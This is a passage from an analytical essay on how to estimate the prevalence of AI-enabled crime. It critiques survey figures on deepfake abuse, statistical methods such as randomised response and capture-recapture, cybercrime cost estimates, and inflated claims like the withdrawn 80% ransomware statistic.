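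False positives could also affect the study's most surprising result. Among victims, 26.6% of boys said that AI was involved, compared with 9.0% of girls, and the researchers concluded that AI-facilitated victimisation disproportionately targeted boys. But fewer boys than girls were victims, so as a share of everyone surveyed, about 2.8% of boys and 1.7% of girls reported an experience involving AI. That gap is small enough to be chance, and ten boys answering yes to everything as a joke would also account for it. Boys may also be quicker to suspect AI, since more boys than girls had used it to change a voice or make pornographic images.

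The two studies can also be checked against each other. Umbach and colleagues found that 3.7% of Australian adults had been victims of deepfake sexual videos by mid-2023. Nearly three years later, when such tools were much easier to use, about 2.2% of Australian teenagers reported AI of any kind in either type of offence. The adults had had more years in which to become victims, although deepfakes only appeared in late 2017. Even so, it would be surprising if the narrower offence had been more common at the earlier date, so at least one of the surveys is probably very inaccurate.

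### From about 200 children to 1.2 million

The most widely quoted survey figure on AI-enabled misuse comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). The statement, issued in February, announced that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The surveys covered about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, 11,000 in all. For each country, the researchers multiplied the share who said yes by the population of that age and by the estimated share of children who use the internet, then added up the results.

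UNICEF Innocenti later published the question and the results for nine of the countries. Interviewers asked children how often certain things had happened in the past year, including "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Children could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often, and every answer except "never" counted as a yes. The total for the nine countries was 1.1 million. The third column below shows how many children would have said yes in a sample of exactly 1,000 per country.

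| Country | Said yes | Children in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 30 | 502,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 12 | 280,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 14 | 180,000 |
| Six other countries | 0.4% to 4.3% | 122 | 152,000 |

Three countries therefore supply 86% of the total, and their figures come from the answers of about 56 children. In Pakistan, 12 children said yes, and each represents more than 23,000 others. Even if all 12 answered accurately, chance alone could put Pakistan's total anywhere from about 145,000 to 490,000. UNICEF's statement also put the rate at 1 in 25 in some countries. Among the nine published countries, only the Dominican Republic and North Macedonia reached that level, and together they contribute about 5% of the total.

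The nine countries have about 59 million internet-using children of this age. If 1% of those who were not victims wrongly said yes, they would account for roughly half of the 1.1 million. The low rates in some countries suggest that the error was smaller. In Montenegro only 0.4% of children said yes, so at most about 0.4% did so by mistake, allowing for sampling error. If that rate of mistakes applied everywhere, the total would fall to about 880,000. But mistakes may be more common where children understand the question differently. For example, a 12-year-old might count a crude joke made with a face filter.

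The answers from Pakistan are hard to interpret. There, 0.1% of children said someone had shared sexual images of them without permission, while 1.2% said someone had made fake ones with AI. In Brazil the two rates were almost equal. Fakes may be more common than leaked photographs in Pakistan, or children there may find it easier to admit to a fake, since it doesn't imply that they ever posed for a picture. Some children may have misunderstood the question. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking the countries, partly because children's willingness to talk about abuse varies so much between them.

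The error in the other direction could be larger. An offender can make a fake image without ever showing it to the child, and the report notes that children may be unaware of such images. If half of the victims didn't know, the true number would be double the number who could truthfully say yes. Nobody has measured either error, so the true number of victims could be higher or lower than 1.1 million, which is an estimate of how many children in nine countries would say yes to the question.

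The survey also can't show a trend. UNICEF described the threat as fast-growing and said the new evidence confirmed its scale, but the researchers first asked about AI in the second round of surveys, in 2024–25, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. Repeating the question in the same countries would allow a comparison, and the errors would matter less if they stayed about the same between rounds.

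### Asking about friends

Surveys can also ask people what has happened to others. Cubitt and colleagues asked respondents whether any of their friends had been victims and whether AI was involved. They report that 3.9% of teenagers had experienced victimisation involving AI or had a friend who had, compared with 2.2% who reported it about themselves. The 3.9% is not the share of teenagers who are victims, because one victim with 20 friends in the survey could produce 21 yes answers.

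Researchers can correct for this by asking how many friends each person has. If respondents have ten friends on average and 2% of respondents have one friend who is a victim, about 0.2% of the friends are victims. This method, known as network scale-up, also requires an estimate of how many victims tell their friends. In the Australian survey, about 34% of victims had told no one, and another small group had told only a chatbot. Victims who confided in a friend may not have known that AI was involved, or may not have mentioned it.

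### Questions that protect offenders

Offenders know better than victims whether AI was used, but they have reason to deny it. In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of adults admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake sexual video. Nobody can tell how many others kept quiet, or how many of the 1.8% were joking. Researchers who study drug use and tax evasion have the same problem and sometimes use questions designed so that no individual answer is incriminating.

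The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first of these, randomised response, in 1965. In one common version, each person rolls a die in private before answering the question "Have you used AI to deceive someone out of money?" Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, and anyone who rolls a six must say no. Everybody else answers truthfully. The researcher never sees the die, but knows that on average one sixth of the people had to say yes and four sixths told the truth:

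*share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true rate*

If 20% say yes, subtracting the forced 16.7% leaves 3.3%, and dividing by two thirds gives a true rate of 5%. This protects respondents, because only about one in five of those who said yes would be an offender.

The die adds noise, so the method needs a much larger sample. With 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 7.6 times as many people. If the true rate were 1%, it would take about 33 times as many.

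Some people also break the rules. An innocent person who rolls a one may not want to say yes to such a question. If 10% of those required to say yes said no instead, the share saying yes would fall from 20% to 18.3%, and the estimated rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

In a list experiment, researchers split the sample into two groups at random and give one group a list of four harmless statements, such as "I changed a password this month". The other group gets the same list plus a fifth statement, "I used AI to make a sexual image of someone I know." People say only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the average is 1.80 in the first group and 1.85 in the second, about 5% of people have done what the fifth statement describes.

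List experiments are even less precise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, since answering "five" admits the offense. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

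Neither method removes false positives. Suppose 2% of people ignore the instructions and answer at random. With the die, they say yes half the time instead of one sixth of the time, which adds one percentage point to the estimated rate. In the list experiment, their answers average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, which also adds one point. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested a related technique in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) by asking about things that almost nobody in their sample had experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. The technique still produced rates of several per cent.

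These methods therefore suit secret behavior that is common. A university could use a list experiment to learn whether 20% or 50% of its students secretly use chatbots for coursework, but not whether 0.1% or 0.5% of them make deepfakes of classmates. Household surveys also reach mainly amateur offenders.

### What offenders tell one another

Professional criminals discuss their work on online forums, where researchers can read their posts without questioning them. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects these posts and shares them with other academics. By 2018 its CrimeBB archive held more than 48 million posts from about a million accounts. An archive like this lets researchers follow the same forums from before ChatGPT's release to the present.

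Early counts of posts on criminal forums found little interest in AI. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), a report by the security company Sophos, examined four forums a year after ChatGPT appeared. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many users doubted that the tools were useful, and some suspected that the criminal chatbots on sale were scams. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these counts now serve mainly as a baseline.

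A post about AI isn't evidence that its author used it in a crime, because the author may be asking whether a tool works, passing on a news story or trying to sell something. In July 2023, the security firm Netenrich reported an advertisement for a chatbot called FraudGPT that claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews. No outsider could check that number, and the seller had a reason to inflate it.

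The people who post are also unrepresentative of offenders. Beginners ask questions in public, while established gangs tend to use private channels. Many members read without posting, and others say less because they assume that police and researchers are watching. Posts are also a poor unit of measurement because one enthusiast can write hundreds.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 active accounts and 300 of them have mentioned AI. Researchers read the posts of a random 100 of these accounts and find that 20 describe using AI in an offence. They can estimate that about 60 accounts, or 0.6% of the forum, have described such use. If only one in ten of the people who used AI this way ever mentions it, the real share is 6%. As with enforcement counts, the estimate depends on an unknown probability, which here is the chance that offenders will talk about what they did.

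The chance that an offender who uses AI mentions it probably changes over time. Criminals discuss a tool when it is new, unreliable or hard to obtain and stop once everyone has it, just as few people now post about using a search engine. Mentions of AI could therefore fall while its use rises.

Researchers could estimate how likely members are to mention using AI by looking at how often they mention a tool whose use is already known. If nearly all members hide their location with a virtual private network, but only 5% of accounts describe doing so, then a 0.6% rate for AI would suggest that about 12% use it. This estimate would be rough, and too high, because AI is newer and more interesting to talk about. Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by repeating the comparison with several tools of different ages.

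## Combining sources into a range

Estimates from bans, complaints and forum posts all depend on the chance that a real case gets recorded, and that chance is usually a guess. Researchers can sometimes measure it by comparing two lists of the same kind of offender. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They net some, mark them, put them back and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

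### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose that an AI provider has found 400 fraud operations that use AI, that the police have found 200, and that 40 operations are on both lists. The provider found 40 of the police's 200, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all operations, its 400 are a fifth of the total, which must be 2,000:

*total = list A × list B ÷ overlap*

The two lists contain 560 different operations, so the formula implies that nobody has found the other 1,440.

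The overlap is the smallest of the three numbers and the easiest to get wrong. If the provider and the police share tips, the overlap might be 100, and the formula would give 800. If the provider knows operations by their email addresses and the police know them by their bank accounts, staff might recognise only 10 of the 40 matches, and the formula would give 8,000. Chance alone would put the estimate between about 1,500 and 2,600, so shared tips and missed matches matter more.

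Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) show that the estimate is too low when inclusion on one list raises the chance of inclusion on the next, as happens with shared tips. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from a group that estimates deaths in wars, describes the reverse problem, which can arise when opposing organisations gather the lists. A victim who went to a human rights group may have been very unlikely to go to the state, so the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

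Differences in how well offenders hide also distort the estimate. Suppose 1,000 careless gangs each have a 30% chance of being on each list, and 9,000 careful gangs have a 1% chance. Each list will contain about 390 gangs, and about 91 will be on both. The formula gives about 1,670 gangs when there are 10,000, because nearly all the gangs on both lists are careless. Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that with two large lists, such differences always push the estimate down. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of all cases, and the formula gives only five ninths of the true total. With three or more lists, the error can go either way.

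A two-list estimate is best read as a minimum if staff matched the records well and the lists don't come from organisations that offenders or victims choose between.

### Phishing sites and modern slavery

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two sets of reports on phishing websites over 80 days. The researchers grouped sites that behaved alike into scams. They estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of the scams, but about 80% of the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses involved in phishing. Estimating the totals therefore means multiplying the number of known scams by 2.5, but the number of known blocks by only 1.25. Several scams can share a block, so a list that misses one scam may still include its block because of another. The researchers note that the reports may favour certain kinds of phishing. If both sets favour the same kinds, the reports missed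 more than these figures suggest.

Websites suit the method because they are easy to match. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* explains how the centre checks whether several reports refer to the same activity, and defines an attack as a phishing site that targets a specific brand or entity.

People are harder to match, and the best-known use of the method on a hidden crime has led to a long dispute. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015), in *Modern slavery in the UK*, estimated the number of potential victims in 2013 from lists compiled by the police, local authorities, charities and others. The lists named 2,744 people, and about nine in ten of them were on only one list. The researchers' estimate was about 11,300, and the government published a range of 10,000 to 13,000 before Parliament passed the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

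With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for shared tips by adding a term to their model for each pair of lists. The term measures whether being on one list changes a person's chance of being on the other. Bales and colleagues included only the terms that passed a test of statistical significance. They then calculated the margin of error as if they had known from the start which terms to include.

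Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested this procedure on 10,000 simulated sets of lists for which they knew the true total. The "95%" ranges contained the truth 39.1% of the time. They also analysed the real lists in other ways:

| Terms in the model | Estimated victims | Stated 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of lists that passed the test | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
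| All pairs of lists | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Pairs and groups of three, dropping the least useful | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

The third model allows the connection between two lists to depend on whether the person is also on a third. Bales and colleagues had assumed there are no such effects. Every model needs some assumption of this kind, because five lists produce 31 counts and a model with every possible effect has 32 unknowns. Researchers can't use the data to check an assumption about people who are on no list.

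*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to a reply by its critics, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), the paper argued that rich countries had no reliable way to count victims before the method existed, and that the objections to it would disqualify statistical modelling in general. The critics accepted that a newer correction, which widens the UK range to between 9,300 and 14,300, was promising. But the correction doesn't address effects among three lists, which the critics had never seen anyone explain intuitively.

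Silverman, the estimate's main statistician, has been cautious too. His *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. In the ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), he called the original work "always tentative" and probably conservative. The ONS recommended against repeating the method that year, citing changes to the data as well as problems with the model.

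Binette and Steorts checked the method against known totals. In one test, local authorities had listed 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and the researchers used the pattern among those 40 to estimate the 94. Across about ten such tests, four versions of the method gave estimates that were typically 15% to 40% too low, and their 95% ranges contained the true total 60% to 90% of the time. Binette and Steorts considered this highly encouraging, but warned that the tests leave out the people who matter most, those whom nobody has listed.

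The critics are right that the published range was too narrow. The three models in the table, all fitted to the same lists, give a combined range of about 4,400 to 20,800 victims. This wider range still rules out some claims, such as that the authorities already knew about nearly all the victims, but only if one of the models is roughly right.

### Could lists of AI incidents work?

Lists of AI-enabled misuse would break most of the method's assumptions. OpenAI found one scam group through a lead from WhatsApp, so the two companies' lists are not independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news stories, so their overlap would mainly reflect shared sources. An estimate from two providers' lists would also leave out gangs that use only open-weight models.

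Matching would also be difficult. Providers choose their own names for the operations they report, so outsiders can't tell whether two companies have written about the same gang. The companies would have to compare phone numbers, bank accounts or cryptocurrency addresses, perhaps through a third party that sees only coded versions.

The method also assumes that the population stays the same while the lists are compiled, but fraud operations open, close and change names. Statisticians can partly relax this assumption. *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) extends the method to lists that cover different but overlapping periods or regions.

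Phishing websites are the most promising case. Researchers could take two independent feeds, estimate the total number of sites from the overlap, and inspect a random sample for signs of AI. AI-generated abuse images may also be suitable, because two tip lines could match files by their hashes, but they would have to compare their lists before sharing any hashes. In either case, the estimate would cover only material that someone could have reported, not images that never left their maker's computer.

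### Adding one assumption at a time

When no second list exists, researchers can still calculate how high and how low the true figure could be. Economists call this partial identification, or bounding. It starts with the range the data allow without any assumptions, then adds assumptions one by one, so readers can see how much each one narrows the range and reject any they don't believe.

Suppose that 2% of fraud complaints mention AI. This proves very little about how many of the frauds involved AI, because every mention could be mistaken and every other victim could have failed to notice. The estimator then adds three assumptions:

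| Assumption added | Share of complaints that involved AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Between 10% and 30% of mentions are wrong | 1.4% to 99.8% |
| Victims notice at least 10% of real AI use | 1.4% to 18% |
| Victims notice no more than 50% of real AI use | 2.8% to 18% |

If all the assumptions hold, the AI share lies between about 3% (2% × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 2.8%) and 18% (2% × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). The calculation gives no reason to treat the midpoint, about 10%, as more likely than 5%.

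The table also shows that researchers should next study how often victims notice AI use. If they learned that victims notice between 20% and 40% of it, the range would shrink to between 3.5% and 9%. Learning that exactly 20% of mentions were wrong would barely change the range, leaving it between 3.2% and 16%. Researchers could estimate how often victims notice by taking frauds that police have solved, checking the offenders' devices for AI tools, and asking the victims what they had noticed. Police probably solve the clumsier frauds, so the result might overstate how much victims notice in general.

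The assumption that victims notice at least 10% of AI use may be too optimistic. Comparing Barracuda's data with the FBI's suggested that only about one in 25 victims of AI-written business emails noticed and reported the AI. If that were typical of all fraud, the upper limit in the table would be 45%.

We can also combine bounds from different sources. Suppose a second study, using different data, puts the AI share of the same complaints between 10% and 35%. If both sets of assumptions are right, the true share must be in both ranges, between 10% and 18%. If the second study instead gave 25% to 40%, the ranges would not overlap and at least one assumption would have to be wrong, which averaging the two would hide. The slavery research has a similar conflict. Whitehead and colleagues point to two published estimates of the number of victims in the Netherlands in 2014, one of 14,026 to 23,874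 and the other of 7,040 to 8,450.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates a range for worldwide losses from the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, so losses in the same proportion elsewhere would bring the total to $63 billion. The paper then assumes that victims report between 10% and 90% of losses, which gives a range of $70 billion to $630 billion. The upper figure is probably too high for reported types of crime, because it assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, and people who lose more are probably more likely to complain.

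### A $500 billion estimate of cybercrime

Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, set out to measure current cybercrime so that AI companies could judge how much a given increase would matter. They reviewed 27 estimates. Seven came directly from published sources, and 20 were their own rough calculations from other people's data. They rejected the largest, $22.5 trillion, because it measured potential rather than actual damage.

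Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines three sources:

| Part | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' losses and repairs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | $200 billion |
| Individuals' losses | US survey of about 10,000 adults in 2020 | $200 billion |
| Spending on prevention | Market research on security spending | $100 billion |

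For businesses, the researchers multiplied the share that had suffered a harmful breach by the average cost of the worst breach, which gives $726 per surveyed business. They tripled this to include other incidents, then scaled it up to all British businesses, the public sector and the world economy. Their inputs give roughly $175 billion, which they round up.

The tripling is a judgement. If the worst incident were a company's only cost, the business total would be about $60 billion. Firms that reported breaches had about 20 a year on average, and if each cost as much as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the truth is much nearer the lower figure, because a few large incidents probably account for most losses. That is reasonable, but the range of business totals possible under this one assumption is wider than the interval they give for all cybercrime.

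The figure for individuals depends on few survey responses. Bank and card fraud makes up 78% of the average loss in the American survey, but only about 1.1% of respondents, roughly 110 people, reported losing money to it. The survey also covered only six types of crime, so the researchers divided the result by the share of cybercrime that those six represent. Their table appears to be inconsistent, because it gives this share as 14% but the formula beside it uses 30%. Using 30% produces about $207 billion, close to the published figure, while using 14% produces about $444 billion and would raise the overall total to roughly $740 billion.

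The researchers' interval would still contain that total. They don't show a calculation for the interval, which seems to reflect their judgement of their own uncertainty. Another part of the report gives a range of $200 billion to $550 billion. They set out to find an order of magnitude, and the evidence supports hundreds of billions of dollars much better than tens of billions or tens of trillions.

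### A rise that nobody could see

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% increase adds $100 billion, a level of harm that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic. OpenAI's framework, for example, refers to "hundreds of billions" of dollars, though some other companies have dropped explicit figures. Lower thresholds need much smaller increases. A 2% rise adds $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion, the figure in xAI's framework and a California law on AI. The researchers note that attackers could cause a 20% rise just by using AI to do their existing work more efficiently.

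If the starting cost of cybercrime is at the lower end of the interval, however, AI would have to double it to add $100 billion. At the upper end, a 10% rise would be enough.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect a 20% rise from the existing data. This is because the errors change from year to year. If they were constant, they would not hide a trend, even with an interval this wide. Losses reported to the FBI rose by more than that, 26%, between 2024 and 2025, but if the share of losses that victims reported had gone from 10% to 12.6%, it would explain the whole rise without any growth in crime. Even if losses did rise, researchers would still need to separate the effect of AI from other causes. AI also helps defenders, so total losses could fall while AI-enabled attacks increased.

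The researchers therefore propose tracking AI's effect without relying on the total. They would choose a set of typical attacks, such as a ransomware attack from break-in to payment, and weight each by its share of the damage. For each, they would monitor signs of AI use, including AI-generated code in malware and changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then periodically estimate whether AI had added, say, 20% to the damage from a type of crime.

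This would probably detect a large change sooner than the totals would. The final step is still expert judgement, like the OECD's choice of 27% for fake shoes. The panel could make its judgement easier to check by publishing each member's estimate and reasons, and recording predictions that later evidence could prove wrong.

### What a published estimate should state

A reader needs seven facts to judge an estimate. The table shows how the illustrative estimate of AI in fraud complaints would supply them.

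| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Fraud complaints, not victims or money lost |
| Definition | AI output formed part of the fraud |
| Source | All complaints to one national reporting centre |
| Detection assumption | Victims notice 10% to 50% of AI use, and 10% to 30% of mentions are wrong |
| Range | 3% to 18% |
| Date | Complaints made in 2025, analysed in 2026 |
| Funder | The organisation that paid, and anything it sells that the figure might promote |

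Publishers of estimates most often leave out the detection assumption, and without it a range means little. The date should cover the detection tools as well as the data, because detectors become outdated. A share should come with its total, here all fraud complaints, so that readers don't mistake it for the share of all fraud or of all AI use.

Publishing the data and formulas lets other people correct mistakes. Whitehead and colleagues could test the slavery estimate because Bales and colleagues had published the number of people on each combination of lists. Anyone can find the 14% and the 30% in the cybercrime estimate because its inputs are published. Most figures from security companies can't be checked this way.

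### Proposals for shared data

Better estimates will also need more complete records of AI-enabled crime. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a report by the university and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The report proposes an AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency, which would collect data from all British police forces and log how criminal groups use AI. It also proposes a working group on AI-enabled crime at Europol, the EU's police agency. After four months of interviews with officials, companies and police, the researchers reported a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime from a low starting point. Later researchers could use the log to check such impressions against case files.

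Lukosiute and colleagues call for more frequent victim surveys that use the same questions in several countries, which would reduce the need to scale up British or American results to the size of the world economy.

A shared database can destroy the overlap between sources that capture–recapture needs, as happened with modern slavery referrals in the UK. Since the Home Office took over the referral system in 2019, its staff have merged several referrals of one person into a single record, which removes duplicates but also the overlap. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) still recommends capture–recapture as the least biased method for the UK. The University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman worked when he published his 2019 paper, carried out the review. It recommends keeping the source of every referral and building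 a data warehouse that agencies can share.

An AI crime taskforce could avoid the same mistake by recording every organisation that reported a case, and whether one had tipped off another. A log of AI-enabled frauds alone can't show what share of all fraud they represent, so the taskforce should also have investigators check a random sample of all fraud files for AI use each year, using the same definition.

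## How inflated estimates arise and affect policy

Some of the most widely quoted figures on hidden crime have no method that anyone could check. In 2008 the US Congress passed the PRO-IP Act, which raised the penalties for infringing intellectual property rights and told GAO to report on how well anyone could measure the damage from fakes. GAO interviewed officials and experts and reviewed existing studies for its report, *Intellectual Property* (2010). Yager (2010), in *Observations on Efforts to Quantify the Economic Effects*, presented the main findings to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency.

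### Three figures that nobody could trace

The auditors tried to find the origin of three popular estimates, all of which people attributed to US government agencies.

| Estimate | Supposed source | What the agency told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits cost US businesses $200–250 billion a year | FBI press release, 2002 | It had no record of the data or method |
| Counterfeits cost US businesses $200 billion and 750,000 jobs a year | US customs press release, 2002 | The figures were of uncertain origin and discredited |
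| Counterfeits have cost the US car parts industry $3 billion in sales | Federal Trade Commission, according to a trade association | It found no record, and officials could not recall ever producing the figure |

Neither agency could explain its number, so the first two estimates may agree only because one agency copied the other or both copied a third source. If they were right, American businesses alone would have been losing as much as the OECD's upper estimate for all international trade in physical fakes, which was $200 billion in 2005.

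People kept using figures after they had been withdrawn. US customs told its staff in March 2009 not to quote the $200 billion, but GAO found another part of the same department still quoting it a year later. The OECD had repeated the $3 billion in its own report, citing the trade association, which cited the Federal Trade Commission.

GAO found no better support for a popular rule of thumb, usually credited to the International Chamber of Commerce, that counterfeit goods make up 5 to 7% of world trade. In 2004 New York City's Comptroller multiplied 6%, the middle of that range, by world trade of $7.6 trillion to get $456 billion. The OECD later put the share at just under 2%, which would have given about $145 billion.

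Such figures mattered in debates about the law. *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*, by Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on copyright and internet policy, points out that the PRO-IP Act cited similar studies as a reason for passing it. Congress had therefore raised the penalties before it asked whether the evidence was sound. The group also wanted the US Trade Representative to consider GAO's findings, because rights holders submit loss figures when that office decides which countries to put on its watch lists. In December 2010 another campaign group, KEI (2010), published long extracts from Yager's paper for a Geneva meeting on enforcement.

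Some critics thought GAO had been too dismissive. Ezell, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in an opinion piece for The Hill, *GAO report on economic impact from IP theft underwhelms*, that good estimates existed and GAO should at least have mentioned them. One, from the US International Trade Commission, put American losses from Chinese infringement at $48.2 billion in 2009. Another put the cost of international intellectual property theft at more than $320 billion a year. He also objected to GAO saying that counterfeiting "may" slow economic growth, because he thought it plainly does.

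These estimates don't validate the three that GAO examined. The $48.2 billion covers one country and includes lost royalties and licence fees, and the $320 billion covers much more than counterfeits. GAO also agreed that the problem was sizeable and that the harm generally outweighed any benefits. Ezell's stronger criticism was that GAO had recommended no steps towards better estimates. If an audit discredits the available numbers without proposing a replacement, people will probably go on using them.

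### Counting every fake as a lost sale

Many loss estimates assume that everyone who bought a fake would otherwise have bought the genuine article at full price. The loss is really a product of three numbers:

*loss = fakes sold × share of buyers who would have bought the real thing × price of the real thing*

Suppose a market trader sells 1,000 fake handbags at £30 each, and the real bag costs £1,000. If every buyer would have bought the real bag, the brand lost £1 million. If one buyer in fifty would have, it lost £20,000.

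GAO concluded that a fake replaces a genuine sale one for one only if it is nearly identical in quality and the buyer pays the full retail price without knowing it is fake. Fake medicines can meet these conditions, especially when they reach patients through ordinary pharmacies. Pirated films rarely do, because buyers usually know the films are pirated.

The limited evidence suggests that each illegal copy replaces far less than one purchase. Yager cites a survey of American students by Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel, in which five illegal music downloads replaced about one purchase. For that sample, assuming that every download replaced a purchase would overstate the loss about fivefold. Another study found that downloads had no effect on record sales. Students in 2003 are a poor guide to today's shoppers, but the software industry's estimate of $9 billion in American losses for 2008 assumed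 that every illegal copy replaced a purchase.

The price used to value counterfeits is just as uncertain. In January 2010 US customs announced that it had seized 252,968 DVDs with counterfeit trademarks, worth more than $7.1 million (about $28 a disc) at the manufacturer's suggested price and $204,904 (about 81 cents a disc) at their "domestic value".

Estimates of AI-enabled fraud can be inflated if they count every loss in which AI played a part as a loss that AI caused.

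### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The researchers labelled eight gangs as users of AI and counted all 2,272 of the gangs' attacks in 2024, without examining individual attacks for traces of AI. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, summarised the rule in a comment reposted on Hacker News as covering any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". If a gang had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all its attacks that year would count.

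The evidence for the labels was also thin. Only two of the references the paper cites for the eight gangs mention AI in their titles. One is a prediction that Akira, which had 314 attacks in the count, was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, the year after the counted attacks. The other is for FunkSec, whose 74 attacks make up 2.6% of the total. The paper also cites a public list of criminals and state hackers who use AI, but being on that list doesn't show how many of a gang's attacks involved AI.

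The total of 2,811 attacks is a bigger problem. The paper presents it as all recorded ransomware attacks, but it matches another of the paper's tables, which lists the ten leading "AI-associated" gangs:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Part of the 80.83% |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
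| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
| **All ten** | **2,811** | **2,272** |

The sum is exact, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten selected gangs, with every other ransomware gang left out. If there had been 5,000 attacks in all that year, the eight gangs would have accounted for 45% of them, even under the researchers' generous rule. All ten gangs are listed as AI-associated in the paper's own table, so applying the rule consistently would have given 100% of the ten-gang total.

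The trade press accepted the number without question. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, concluded that criminals had adopted AI faster than predicted. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* also linked to the paper.

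Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the gangs, then called the findings "almost complete nonsense". He noted that the paper described Emotet as AI-driven, although he said that malware had not existed for many years. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated". Siegel replied that its main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's summary had stated flatly that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks.

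The correction reached fewer readers than the claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that TechRadar had earlier reported that only 20% of ransomware was not AI-powered. The same journalist then covered the withdrawal without mentioning his first story.

Techzine reports that Safe Security funded the collaboration and has two MIT professors on its board, which observers saw as a possible conflict of interest. The funding doesn't prove that anyone set out to produce a high number, and the counting rule would have produced one regardless of who paid. But a company that sells protection has little reason to question such a result before publishing it.

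### Eight million deepfakes

The claim that deepfakes rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025 started with a forecast. In late May 2023, Reuters published *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), a story about AI and the American election. According to a reprint in The Star, *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023), DeepMedia, a company that makes detection tools, estimated that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media worldwide that year, which had seven months left.

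It is unclear who first published the 8 million figure, but *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025*, a document from the vendor Proofly, gives a plausible derivation. It starts from DeepMedia's figure of 500,000 and doubles it every six months, which gives exactly 8 million after two years. The growth rate is older. Discover's *Deepfakes* attributes it to the detection company Sensity, which had found 49,081 deepfake videos online at the time. If the 8 million figure was derived this way, it is not based on any observations from 2024 or 2025.

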